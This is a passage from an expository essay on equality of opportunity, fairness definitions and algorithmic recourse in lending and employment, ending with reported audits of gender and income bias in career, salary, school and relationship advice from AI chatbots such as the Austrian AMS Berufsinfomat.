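
Cohen had already joked about an official from the "Ministry of Equality" who calls to ask whether anyone is unusually happy. He accepted that such intrusion is a reason to limit how far a state pursues equality, but denied that it shows that kind of equality is the wrong aim. His reasoning is sound, but he concedes most of what Anderson needs in practice. If an agency can't find out who is responsible without humiliating people, it shouldn't try, even if the distinction is real.

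Roemer's method also avoids this problem, because an official can find a person's type and rank from her record alone. The official doesn't have to ask the steelworker why he smokes, but therefore doesn't learn that his wife died. An agency will misjudge more people if it asks few questions, but if it asks many, it will have to put the carer through an interview about her father.

Even when somebody clearly chose, luck egalitarians have to say how much of the result she should bear. Brouwer and Kloeg give the example of Agnes, who injures herself while rescuing a neighbour from a fire. She took the risk deliberately, but few people would make her pay the whole medical bill. One proposal is that people should bear only the consequences they deserve, and another is that they should bear whichever consequences are best for society. An employer therefore can't work out whether the surcharge should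 be $600 or $3,000 just from knowing that smokers chose to smoke.

### What fair machine learning borrowed

Some computer scientists turned to these theories to define when a model treats groups fairly. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding Fair ML through Economic Models of Equality of Opportunity*, Heidari, Loi and colleagues (2019) showed that several common mathematical definitions of fairness are special cases of equality of opportunity. Each definition separates what a person is accountable for from what she isn't, and requires that people who are alike in what they are accountable for have the same prospects.

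One of these definitions, equality of odds, works as follows. Suppose that 100 people from each of two districts apply for a loan. In one district 80 would repay, and in the other 50 would. The lender meets the definition if it approves the same share of those who would repay in each district, say 90%, and the same share of those who wouldn't, say 10%. It then approves

0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74

people from one district and

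0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 50 = 50

from the other. If people are accountable for whether they would repay, the gap is fair. If more people in the poorer district would default because its main factory keeps laying off workers, the lender is treating a circumstance as if it were effort. The equations come out the same either way.

Heidari and colleagues also describe a luck egalitarian version, following Roemer, that compares people by their rank within their own group, because circumstances affect how much effort people make. The same idea would alter how recourse programs measure the difficulty of a change. Ustun and colleagues counted how many people in the whole population an applicant would have to overtake, while Roemer would count only people in her own group. Saving another $5,000 might take her past 5% of all applicants but past 15% of those who, like her, left school at sixteen. By Roemer's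 measure, the change would be three times as hard.

Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) applied equality of opportunity to recourse in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*. They simulated people repeatedly trying to improve their scores and compared groups by the effort and time each successful attempt took.

A change that would be enough to get a loan today may not be enough later, because other applicants are improving too. Suppose, with invented figures, that one group starts 10 points below a lender's threshold, another starts 30 points below, and everyone can gain 10 points a year. If the threshold is fixed, the first group needs one year to reach it and the second needs three. If competition for a limited number of loans raises the threshold by 5 points a year, each group closes the gap by only 5 points a year, so the first needs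 two years and the second needs six. A list of suggested changes based only on today's threshold would not show the extra time. Bell and colleagues also tested a way of rewarding effort so that people who start further back don't have to work so much harder for the same result.

Somebody has to choose the groups before the computer can compare them. If a programmer compares men with women, a man who cares for his father gets no allowance for it. If she compares carers with everyone else, he does, but she needs to know who the carers are. She can use mathematics to work out what follows from each choice, and perhaps that two of her aims conflict, but not to decide whether caring for a parent counts as a choice, like smoking, or as something a person can't change, like age.

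### What the public thinks people choose

Roemer would let each society decide what people control, so it matters whether its members agree. For *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues surveyed 576 Americans about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of committing crimes. They asked whether it was fair to use each of ten features in bail decisions. They also asked people to rate each feature on eight properties, including relevance and whether a person could change it "by making a choice or decision".

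People were more likely to call a feature fair if they thought a person could change it by choice, but relevance mattered far more. Each extra point on the seven-point scale for choice multiplied the odds of a "fair" answer by 1.18, while each extra point for relevance multiplied them by 2.47. Suppose that someone is evenly split on whether a feature is fair. One more point for choice raises the chance that she calls it fair from 50% to 54%, and one more for relevance raises it to 71%. Going from one end of the choice scale to the other multiplies the odds by

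1.18⁶ ≈ 2.7

which is only slightly more than a single point of relevance does.

Of 196 respondents recruited through an online work platform, 95% thought it fair to use a defendant's current charges when deciding bail, and 94% thought it fair to use his own criminal history. Only 30% thought it fair to use the safety of his neighbourhood, 26% the criminal records of his family and friends, and 21% his education and behaviour at school. Education came last, although recourse researchers often treat it as something people can act on. The example question asked about high school grades, which an adult can no longer change and which may seem to have little to do with bail.

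The respondents disagreed considerably about what people can change. On a scale from 0 (answers spread evenly) to 1 (complete agreement), agreement about choice was below 0.5 for all ten features. Yet one simple formula that weighed the eight properties the same way for everyone predicted about 88% of the fairness judgments on the work platform. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason about fairness in similar ways but disagree mainly about which properties each feature has, and they hope that better data could settle some of these disagreements.

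Data about what people do may not settle disagreements about choice, partly because respondents can interpret the question in two ways. The researchers introduced choice as a property with the luck egalitarian idea that people should answer for what they chose, but then asked whether a person can change the feature. A man's criminal record may result entirely from his choices, but nothing he does now will erase it. One respondent could therefore rate it high and another low while agreeing on every fact about him, because they are answering different questions.

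In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022) asked 329 Americans about bail again. People on the left and the right ranked the features in much the same order, but those on the left gave lower fairness ratings throughout. People with personal experience of something similar, such as a bail hearing, also judged differently from those without. According to the same paper, Albach and Wright extended the 2018 survey to loans, insurance rates, unemployment aid and three other kinds of decision, and found mostly consistent judgments across all six.

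In a larger pair of experiments, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025, *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*) asked 1,193 people about algorithms that deliberately favour disadvantaged groups in hiring and bail decisions. In hiring, liberals liked these algorithms as much as ones that treated everyone alike, whereas conservatives considered them as unfair as discriminatory ones. The researchers attributed part of the split to different beliefs about which groups, if any, society has held back. Telling people that the system was unjust didn't change their views. People who disagree about which groups have been held back would probably also disagree about which facts about a person count as circumstances.

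Roemer expected the lists to differ between countries too, but there is little evidence on this. Of the 39 studies that Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) reviewed in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, 23 came from the United States and one each from Germany, South Korea and China. An Austrian or Indian agency that wanted to know what its own public regards as a choice would have to rely mostly on studies of Americans' views on bail.

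## Asking the person: proposals and experiments on who sets the limits

Surveys can show what the public thinks people control, but not what a particular applicant could change about her own life, which often only she knows. Some researchers therefore propose asking her, or people in a similar position, before a program recommends anything.

### Panels, appeals and a cap on burdensome advice

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano begin with how a refusal affects someone's plans. A woman may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better job, and the job to support her family, so being refused the loan can disrupt the whole plan. They cite a New Jersey study of people who had lost their driving licences, in which 42% said they had also lost their jobs, and 45% of that group said they couldn't find another. To make a new plan, a person has to know what she could change that would lead to a different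 decision, and it has to be a change she is able to make.

This is why they want panels of affected people and experts from the humanities and social sciences, rather than programmers, to decide which features are actionable. The panels could also regularly check whether the features in the model still measure what the lender cares about.

A panel that included a debt adviser and a few borrowers would probably have noticed that some people can't pay down a student loan or open a savings account. But a panel makes rules for groups. It might rule out advising undocumented immigrants to open savings accounts, but it couldn't know that one applicant is looking after a father with dementia. The paper also leaves open who would choose the members and what would happen if the borrowers disagreed with the experts.

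Some of the paper's other remedies would help individual applicants. Because data often contain errors, the lender would tell an applicant how to appeal if she thinks her record should already show the required values. A relative or other representative could act for someone who can't, such as a hospital patient on morphine whose insurer won't pay for a treatment. The advice could have an expiry date, and until then the lender would have to honour it even if its rules had become stricter. A principle borrowed from European law would also let the applicant benefit if the rules had become milder.

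Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would also cap how burdensome advice may be. If even the easiest route exceeded the cap, the lender would write that recourse doesn't seem feasible, but still describe the route and warn that it may be too burdensome. They hope this would keep people like the would-be pilot with poor eyesight from blaming themselves. They read research by Case and Deaton as linking the despair behind such self-blame to deaths from overdoses, suicide and alcohol among middle-aged white Americans. Those deaths are far removed from a refused loan, so the research is weak evidence about refusal letters, but the worry is reasonable.

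### What a person is really able to do

A cap needs a standard for what is too much. *From Explanation to Recommendation* (Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, 2022) takes its standard from the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen developed. In this approach, how well off people are depends on what they have a real opportunity to do and be, such as being healthy, educated or able to get around. Money matters because people can turn it into such opportunities, but some need more than others to get the same result. Two applicants may each have $3,000 for a course, but if one has depression or no childcare, she will get less opportunity from the money.

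By this standard, an applicant has recourse only if she has a real opportunity to follow the advice, whether or not she wants to. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien give the example of a Canadian who would like to be President of the United States, which the law rules out. A woman who could earn a diploma but decides the loan isn't worth it still has recourse.

Since a program rarely has information about what someone can do, they recommend offering several routes that take different amounts of time and money. One might be quick but expensive, while another might have to wait until the person's children are older. Only 16 of the 60 recourse methods in a survey they cite were designed to offer varied suggestions. They also warn that a long list can overwhelm people, and propose testing with users how many suggestions are best.

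Sullivan and Verreault-Julien are wary of the cap because a lender seldom knows enough about an applicant to call a route too hard for her. If the lender hides the route, she may also think she has fewer options than she does. But Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's sample letter does describe the route, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. They still differ on whether the lender should add that the route is "probably too onerous for you". It would be better to state how much time and money the route usually takes and let the applicant judge whether that is too much.

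The capability approach explains well what to find out about a person, but finding it out is difficult. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien suggest using income, education and health as rough indicators, reasoning that people with more of these can usually do more. That may be true on average, but a lender that used such indicators to choose an applicant's options would be guessing from her poverty what she can manage, and the guess might well be wrong.

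### The case for explaining first

Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh later argued in *Explanation Hacking* (2024) that recourse should not be the main aim of an explanation. They imagine a bank that refuses a 65-year-old a loan mainly because he is close to retirement, but tells him only that he would have got it with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. Like a flipset that leaves out an applicant's age, this explanation is true and gives him something to do, but it hides the main reason.

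They compare this with a fire that spreads through a block of flats because the landlord used illegal, flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed fountains there instead. The tenants could act on this in their next flat, but it would be an absurd explanation because it makes the landlord's fault look like theirs.

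A complex model can produce thousands of true counterfactuals for one decision, so a company can search for one that suits it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this explanation hacking, after "p-hacking", in which researchers try different analyses until a result looks statistically significant. They propose that developers register in advance how their method selects explanations and keep to it, even when an applicant dislikes the result.

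This is also a warning about asking applicants what they can change. The more closely a lender fits its advice to an applicant's wishes, the more reasons it has to leave out the feature that counted most. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh don't object to giving people the advice they want, provided that the lender always explains the main reason for its decision too and labels the advice as a recommendation. That seems right, though they concede that they have no method for identifying the main reason in a complex model. The man of 65 may still want to hear about the debt even after he learns that his age decided the matter.

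### What people do with advice

Researchers can test whether people do better with a list of reasons or a set of targets. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025), Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos asked participants to act as career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship. Each student's CV listed four skills, each rated from zero to five stars. Participants could choose up to four courses over the next three semesters, and each course added one star.

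Participants were trying to get the student accepted, and to do it quickly, because she was struggling to pay her rent and might have to drop out. They earned a bonus of 5 cents for a successful plan that took two semesters and 1 cent for one that took three. The model that judged the applications had no data on her rent or the course timetable.

Participants saw one of two kinds of feedback from the employer. One was a counterfactual, a set of star ratings that would have got the student accepted. The other was a list of "reason codes" that ranked the three most important skills without saying how many stars she needed, much as an American lender lists the main reasons for a refusal. The student could complete the courses needed for the counterfactual's ratings in two semesters under some timetables, but would need three under others, even though a different plan would have taken only two.

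The first experiment compared these two kinds of feedback. The second replaced the counterfactual with a bar chart of how much each skill counted, and the third with two counterfactuals side by side. The researchers analysed results from 100, 100 and 102 people, respectively. The table gives the average number of semesters for successful plans only.

| Experiment and feedback | Students accepted | Semesters, timetable suits the feedback | Semesters, timetable conflicts with it |
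|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1: ranked reasons | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2: bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2: ranked reasons | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3: two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3: ranked reasons | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

In the first experiment, the counterfactual did not get significantly more students accepted than the ranked list did. When the timetable conflicted with the feedback, the counterfactual also led to much slower plans. Successful plans averaged 2.90 semesters, so about nine in ten took three semesters and the rest took two. Most participants had copied the employer's targets. With the ranked list, more noticed that the top skill had no course in the first semester and chose something else.

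Offering two counterfactuals clearly raised the acceptance rate, but didn't shorten plans when neither suited the timetable. When one did, most participants picked it, and their plans took 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 for the ranked list.

In each experiment, about three quarters of participants preferred the other format to the ranked reasons, even when the other format was the single counterfactual, which had slowed them down. They liked being told exactly what to aim for.

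These participants were planning for invented students, so they had less at stake than someone facing eviction. Every skill in the experiments could be improved, so the results don't show how people react when the main reason for a decision is their age, which they can't change. The researchers also designed the conflicting timetables to penalise anyone who followed the advice literally. The experiments show that precise advice can make people overlook a constraint they know about, but not how often this happens in real life.

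### Guessing at preferences, or asking for them

*Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions* (Yadav, Hase and Bansal, 2021) proposes a way to choose a list of suggested changes when it isn't known how hard the applicant would find each one. The aim is for at least one suggestion to suit the applicant. The method generates many plausible applicants with different preferences, then looks for the list on which their easiest options are, on average, as easy as possible.

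Suppose a lender can send two suggestions and three kinds of applicant are equally common. The table gives invented figures for how hard each kind would find three changes.

| | Raise income | Save more | Borrow less |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Second kind | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Third kind | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 4.7 | 4.3 | 6.3 |

The two changes that are easiest on average are saving more and raising income. If the lender sends those, each applicant picks the easier one, and the average difficulty is

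(2 + 2 + 8) / 3 = 4

If it sends "save more" and "borrow less" instead, the average is

(3 + 2 + 2) / 3 ≈ 2.3

So the suggestion that is hardest on average belongs on the list, because it suits people who could not act on the other two. This partly answers the objection that an average cost function favours the majority. Yadav and colleagues tested their method with human judges, who preferred its suggestions 57% of the time and those of the 2019 method by Ustun and colleagues 25% of the time. Their other measures of satisfaction came from simulated users.

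Other researchers ask people directly what they can change. Upadhyay and colleagues describe GAM Coach, a tool that shows users several plans and revises them as users state how far they could change each feature and how hard it would be. In its developers' studies, people found the tool useful and preferred the personalised plans to the standard ones. But those studies measured opinions, and the internship experiments suggest that people can prefer advice that serves them worse.

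### Ruling features out before the search

Tools like GAM Coach collect feedback after making suggestions, so the first suggestions may be impossible for the person reading them. Budde and colleagues ask the person what she can change before the program suggests anything. In the simplest version, an applicant ticks the features she can't change, and the program leaves them out of her action set. She can also rank the remaining features by difficulty or score each on a scale, and the program adjusts her cost function accordingly.

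The applicant can only remove features from a list that programmers have approved. In the main loan test, that list contained income, savings, and the size and length of the loan. It left out education, so a woman who would gladly finish school could not add it.

A ranking also leaves some of the decision with programmers, who have to turn the ranks into numbers. Suppose they give the easiest of four features to change a weight of 1 and the hardest a weight of 7. The weights could rise evenly, as 1, 3, 5 and 7, or slowly at first and then steeply, such as 1, 1.7, 3.7 and 7. The program may recommend different changes depending on which weights the programmers choose, even though the applicant's ranking is the same.

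To see how often people would still get useful advice, Budde and colleagues created artificial loan applicants modelled on the German credit data and gave them randomly chosen limits. They had written the equations linking the applicants' features, so they could run an exact method that accounted for how each change would affect the rest of the record. The method accepted only realistic advice, meaning advice that would give the applicant a record at least as likely, judging by the data, as her old one.

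They compared it with iCARMA, a faster method that uses neural networks to learn from many applicants in advance. For applicants with three or four changeable features, iCARMA took about ten minutes to produce advice for the whole group, while the exact method took over two hours. iCARMA was designed to produce realistic advice but didn't guarantee it.

| Features the applicant can change | Exact method: advice wins approval | iCARMA: advice wins approval | iCARMA: advice is realistic |
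|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 96% | 99.9% | 89% |
| Three | 80% | 99.5% | 69% |
| Two | 54% | 99.1% | 48% |
| One | 22% | 84% | 26% |

iCARMA appears to do far better for people with few options, but most of that advantage disappears when advice also has to be realistic. With one changeable feature, at most 26% of applicants got advice from iCARMA that was both realistic and enough for approval, close to the exact method's 22%. With two or three, iCARMA's upper limit was below the exact method's result.

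Programmers also set the standard for what is "realistic", and it may rule out changes that an unusual person could make. Without this requirement, the exact method succeeded more often, but its success rate still fell as applicants ruled out more features. On records from real loan applicants, again with invented limits, iCARMA's success rate was 88% when all four features were available and 75% when only a random selection was.

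Rankings were less damaging, because they didn't exclude anything. The exact method still found advice for 96% of the artificial applicants. With evenly rising weights, its advice for 44% of them included changing something they had ranked as hardest, compared with 61% when the rankings weren't used. Advice to raise her income is useless to an applicant who ranked income as hardest to change because she can't work longer hours. Budde and colleagues conclude that a program has to let people distinguish "very hard" from "impossible".

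They also tested whether individual limits could hide unfairness. They labelled the artificial applicants white or non-white at random, so race had no connection with income or any other feature. Each applicant could change only two features. They then gave 90% of white applicants and 5% of non-white applicants a "privileged" set of limits, which made them more likely to be able to change their income and savings. Everyone else was more likely to be able to change only the size and length of the loan.

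Non-white applicants then got advice that was less realistic and took more effort to follow, although the model treated them the same as white applicants with the same record. Women already got advice that took more effort than men's, and the new limits hurt non-white women most. An audit that assumed everyone could change the same features would have missed the racial gap. But because the researchers built the difference into the limits, the result shows how such a gap could arise and go unnoticed, and is not evidence that it exists among real borrowers.

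A computer generated all the limits, rankings and scores in these tests, and no real applicant stated a preference. The figures therefore can't show what share of real people would be left without advice, because that depends on what they would rule out if asked.

### Whether people know and report their own limits

People can be wrong about what they can do. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien worry that some will reject advice because they underestimate themselves, or because of what others expect of them. They give the example of a woman who doesn't consider more education because her community would frown on it. Someone who has been poor for years may also have stopped considering things she could do with a little help. If the 58-year-old loan applicant rules out going back to school because teachers once told her she was stupid, a program that uses the limits she sets will reinforce what they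 told her.

Overruling her would be worse in most cases, since a lender knows even less about her than she does. But the program could keep the features she has ruled out in a separate list that she could ignore, showing how much time and money changing each one would normally take and any help available. This would preserve options she had dismissed too quickly, without presenting them as things she ought to do.

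People might also exaggerate their limits. Budde and colleagues assume that applicants will answer truthfully, because someone who lies about what she can change will only get advice that doesn't suit her. This is convincing as long as the answers affect only the advice. They concede that if a government offers extra help to people with no way to improve their result, applicants would have a reason to claim they are stuck. An agency might then ask for proof, as employers are sometimes allowed to when a worker says that she can't complete a walking programme. But getting proof takes effort, and people with the most limits may have the least time to do it.

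Privacy is the most serious objection, because a lender that knows enough to give good advice may know more than an applicant wants to tell it. Asking her to tick boxes reduces the problem, since the woman who cares for her father can rule out earning more without mentioning him. Still, a lender might suspect that someone who can't increase her income is ill or has a family to look after, and treat her as a worse risk. It should therefore keep these answers out of the credit decision, and an independent adviser could collect them so that the lender never sees them. For people who don't want to answer at all, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest offering several different options, which is a reasonable fallback.

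### When there is nothing she can reasonably do

If applicants can rule features out, some will rule out every change that would have helped them. In the artificial loan data, the exact method found no change that would help 78% of those who could change only one feature. A lender with no advice to give still owes such an applicant several things.

Someone who is refused should be told the main reason, even if she can't change it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would require this for every decision, but it matters most when she gets no advice about what to change, because the reason may be the only information she has. If the reason is wrong, she can correct her record. If it is her age or address, she may be able to contest the decision, or at least stop wondering what she did wrong.

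The lender should also count how many applicants reach the cap on burdensome advice. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano point out that if many do, the problem probably lies in the system and not in the applicants. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 refused applicants have no reasonable route to approval, and 240 of those 300 are stuck because of a default many years ago. The lender could then test a model that considers only recent defaults. If that model predicts repayment about as well, the lender has little excuse for keeping the old one.

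None of this requires a lender to approve a loan that the applicant probably can't repay. The loan might leave her worse off, and being unable to improve her record doesn't make her more likely to repay.

A public agency has a greater duty, because it can often change the circumstances that leave a person stuck. Budde and colleagues suggest combining recourse with help from governments or other third parties so that the individual doesn't bear the whole burden, though they note that this takes public money and political support. The Austrian employment service might have had to tell the 58-year-old jobseeker that almost nothing she did would raise her forecast within seven months. Because the agency also decides who gets training, it would then have had to offer her a course or explain why it wouldn't.

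## Chatbots that recommend life changes

The Austrian employment service (AMS) has had a career chatbot online since January 2024. It suggests jobs and training, whereas the score that AMS built did not tell jobseekers how to improve their prospects. Many more people take such questions to general chatbots like ChatGPT. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice.

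Unlike a recourse method, a chatbot has no action set that anyone can inspect. Its answers depend on patterns in the text it learned from, later training by its developer, and its operator's instructions. To find out which changes it treats as possible, researchers have to ask it for advice many times and compare the answers. The most useful comparisons change one fact about the person, such as sex or family income, and keep everything else the same.

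### The Austrian career chatbot

The AMS calls its chatbot the Berufsinfomat. When someone types a question, the software searches the agency's databases of occupations and courses, then sends the question and the results to an OpenAI language model, which writes the answer. According to Kocher (2024), Austria's labour minister at the time, the AMS wanted the chatbot to help people narrow down their choices based on the situation they describe.

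Users soon noticed that the suggestions also depended on who was asking. In *Hat Künstliche Intelligenz ein Geschlecht?*, Prietl (2024) describes a test with two invented 25-year-olds, a woman and a man, who had both passed the Matura, the school-leaving exam that qualifies Austrians for university. The suggestions for the woman included jobs in health care and the creative trades, while the man got technical and commercial jobs.

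Opposition members of parliament Lindner, Holzleitner and Kucharowits (2024) collected more examples in *Inakzeptable Stereotypen und Bias bei der neuen AMS-KI*. They complained that the chatbot had suggested creative jobs to a gay man who had mentioned neither his interests nor his experience. Someone with HIV got a reply saying that employers should be ready to make adjustments, which might include assistive technology and a barrier-free workplace, although people don't need ramps or screen readers just because they have HIV.

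A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a few examples can't show how common such answers were. But Kocher told parliament that the AMS's own department for women's employment tested the chatbot in December 2023 and reported gender-related faults, and that the developers had not fixed all of them by the launch on 3 January.

The developers began repairs that month. By 20 January people had asked about 140,000 questions, and the developers used keywords to pick out some 5,000 that might lead to a gender-biased answer. They built a detector for such questions and a function that rewrites them in gender-neutral form before the software searches the databases. "I am a woman of 25 with the Matura" would presumably become "I am 25 and have the Matura", so a man and a woman would get the same search results. The developers then checked 100 to 200 random questions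 from the gender-related set, and another 100 to 200 from all questions, to see whether the detector missed cases or wrongly flagged others.

Kocher also lists other faults that the developers worked on, including recommending jobs in disability services to users with a disability and jobs in childcare to users with children. In both cases the chatbot seems to have treated a fact about the person's life as an interest. If a user mentions that she uses a wheelchair when she asks about careers, that may matter for choosing a workplace, but she hasn't said that she wants to work with disabled people.

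It is unclear how well the repairs worked. According to the OECD's *Berufsinfomat*, an entry in a register of AI policies, the only major update was a redesign with changes to reduce gender bias. In an interview published by the AMS in June 2026, Thomas Mader, who heads its work on career information, acknowledged that the chatbot had suggested stereotyped jobs and said the agency could not completely stop the language model from using general knowledge alongside the agency's databases. Staff meet every month to review the content and users' negative feedback, but this catches only the mistakes that users notice. A woman who gets a plausible suggestion to train as a nurse has no reason to complain, because she doesn't know what the chatbot would have suggested to a man with the same record.

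### The same job, but a different salary target

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) compares the advice that AI models give men and women about negotiating the terms of a job. The researchers collected 86,000 answers, beginning with 6,000 open questions from an invented man or woman, aged 35 or 45, who was a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant. On average, the models recommended $2,408 more to men. The advice to women contained 80% of all mentions of childcare support, and the advice to men contained 89% of all mentions of working with clients.

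In a stricter experiment, the researchers asked four models 20,000 questions each and signalled the candidate's sex only through a first name and pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries for men. The gap was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. If a man and a woman both got the recommended salary and then a 3% raise every year, he would earn about $18,000 more than her over ten years with the Llama figures and about $182,000 more with the Claude figures. Employers don't always pay what candidates ask for, so the real difference could be smaller.

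The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate could negotiate. Born and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The last column of the table converts each ratio into the chance that a term ranks high for a woman if it has a 50% chance of ranking equally high for a man.

| Term | Odds ratio, women to men | Chance for a woman if a man's is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | 70% |
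| Parental leave | 2.26 | 69% |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | 62% |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | 60% |
| Salary increases | 0.75 | 43% |
| Severance package | 0.73 | 42% |
| Help with relocation | 0.63 | 39% |
| Shares or stock options | 0.61 | 38% |

Ten terms ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men. The researchers then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with the traditional role of breadwinner or caregiver. The prompts had not mentioned children, but terms that respondents associated more strongly with caregiving tended to rank higher for women (the correlation was 0.71).

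One defence of the models is that women may, on average, care more about flexible hours, so different advice for women and men would suit more people than identical advice. Born and colleagues reply that it is discrimination to apply even an accurate average to a woman who has said nothing about her wishes. They also cite research in which men's and women's preferences differed less once people saw how much long-term pay they would lose by choosing family-friendly terms.

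This defence doesn't work for the salary targets, since few people prefer less money for the same job on the same terms. A defender could argue that a lower target is realistic because employers pay women less, much as the AMS argued that its score had to describe the labour market as it is. But the AMS score was a forecast, whereas candidates are supposed to act on a salary target. A woman who asks for less because women usually get less helps to keep the pay gap open.

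Earlier models showed the same pattern. TNW (2025) reported on an audit by Ivan Yamshchikov and colleagues in which changing the person's sex in the prompt, a difference of two letters, changed the recommended salary by $120,000 a year. The pay gaps were widest in law and medicine and almost disappeared in the social sciences. Advice on career choices and goal setting also differed by sex.

### School advice for rich and poor students

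Career advice for adults can at least take their work experience into account. A school counsellor often advises teenagers who have little record of any kind, and Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, tested six models in that role. They wrote 900 short case descriptions and inserted either "a student" or one of 14 more specific labels, such as "a low-income student" or "an Asian female student". The models answered three questions about each case by choosing one of four options. With 15 versions of every description, each model gave

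15 × 900 × 3 = 40,500

answers, so the six gave 243,000. The models included GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and two versions of DeepSeek v3.2.

The researchers combined the three questions into one score for the six kinds of decision where the answers were consistent enough. With 14 labels and nine levels of detail, this gave 756 comparisons with the plain "student" (6 × 14 × 9). The difference was statistically significant in 111 of them (14.7%).

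Family income made the most consistent difference. When the description contained only the label, low-income students scored 0.59 points below the plain "student" in planning for life after school, on a scale from 1 to 4, and affluent students scored 0.39 above, a gap of almost a full point. In advice on college, low-income students scored 0.42 below and affluent students 0.47 above.

Race had a less predictable effect. Asian students got favourable ratings in several areas, much as teachers tend to expect more of them in mathematics. But Black girls also scored higher in college advice than students described only as "student", although research has found that teachers underestimate Black students. Students from immigrant families scored lower on whether they belonged in a programme for gifted children. An operator therefore can't predict a chatbot's biases from research on human biases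 alone.

The descriptions also changed how much the labels mattered. A label moved the score by an average of 0.19 points when the description was vague, such as "hardworking and engaged in class", and by 0.07 when it gave concrete facts, such as grades and attendance. For labels about income and class, the difference fell from 0.31 with no description to 0.08 with average grades. The models seem to have used the label to fill in whatever the description left out.

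### Realism and lowered expectations

A student whose parents can't pay for university has fewer affordable options, and an adviser who ignores this will waste her time. So some of the difference between rich and poor students' scores could be realistic. But the score for life after school combined a question about the student's likely career with questions about her potential and her chance of success, and a lack of money doesn't make a student less talented.

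*Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) calls a model "prestige-seeking" if it recommends famous universities that the student can't realistically reach, and "constraint-adherent" if it recommends reachable universities with little prestige, which may limit her ambitions. A balanced model would recommend universities that are both reasonably prestigious and reasonably reachable.

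In one study, three small models recommended master's programmes to 360 invented students from 40 countries, with different genders and economic classes. Between 52% and 80% of the recommendations were for universities in the United States and Britain. The models recommended more prestigious universities to students from higher economic classes, and steered women towards the social sciences and men towards engineering and computer science.

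To judge whether a university was within reach, the researchers had to write a cost function themselves:

accessibility = e^(−λ × distance)

Distance is the number of kilometres between the capitals of the student's country and the university's, and λ is larger for poorer students, at 0.0001 for the upper class, 0.0005 for the middle class and 0.001 for the lower class. For a university 6,000 km away, the three classes get

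e^(−0.6) = 0.55

e^(−3) = 0.05

e^(−6) = 0.002

The middle figure falls outside the range of 0.2 to 0.6 that the researchers intended for middle-class students at roughly this distance. More seriously, the formula leaves out fees, grants and visa rules. Every university in the student's own country gets the maximum score of 1, however expensive it is, while a distant university that offers her a full scholarship scores almost 0. Shailya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not base the formula on real financial or visa limits. A model that kept poor students close to home would therefore look sensible under this formula, even if it left out their best option.

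A better test is whether the person mentioned the limit herself, and how the chatbot uses it. Suppose a student writes that her parents can't pay anything. If the chatbot lists only three cheap local colleges, it has dropped options without telling her. If it also lists universities that offer full grants, with their deadlines and her likely costs, it accounts for her poverty just as fully and leaves the choice to her. If she had written only that she was "from a working-class family", the chatbot would have even less reason to drop options.

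Advice about moving raises the same difficulty. Born and colleagues found that a woman is less likely than a man to see a paid move near the top of her list, though nobody asked whether she could move. The quality of the information may also depend on where a person lives. Shailya and colleagues cite one study in which models recommended some places far too often and others too rarely when people asked where to relocate. In another study they cite, models' predictions of salaries, employers and commutes were up to 300% worse for small American cities than for the largest ones. A woman in a small town who asks whether to stay or go may therefore get better information about the big city than about the jobs around her.

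### Leaving, talking and doing more

Chatbots also favour some kinds of change over others, whoever is asking. The clearest evidence comes from *Recognition Without Authorization*, in which van Nuenen (2026) gave 11,565 posts from a relationship advice forum on Reddit to four small, cheap models. He compared their answers with the comment that forum users had voted highest, and measured the direction of the advice by counting words:

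leave words / (leave words + stay words)

Leave words include "break up" and "divorce", while stay words include "communicate", "compromise" and "couples therapy". Advice with three leave words and two stay words scores 0.6. The table's last column covers 153 posts where at least 70% of the substantial comments used the language of leaving, mostly because of abuse, infidelity or a threat to someone's safety.

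| Source of advice | All posts | Posts where most commenters favoured leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

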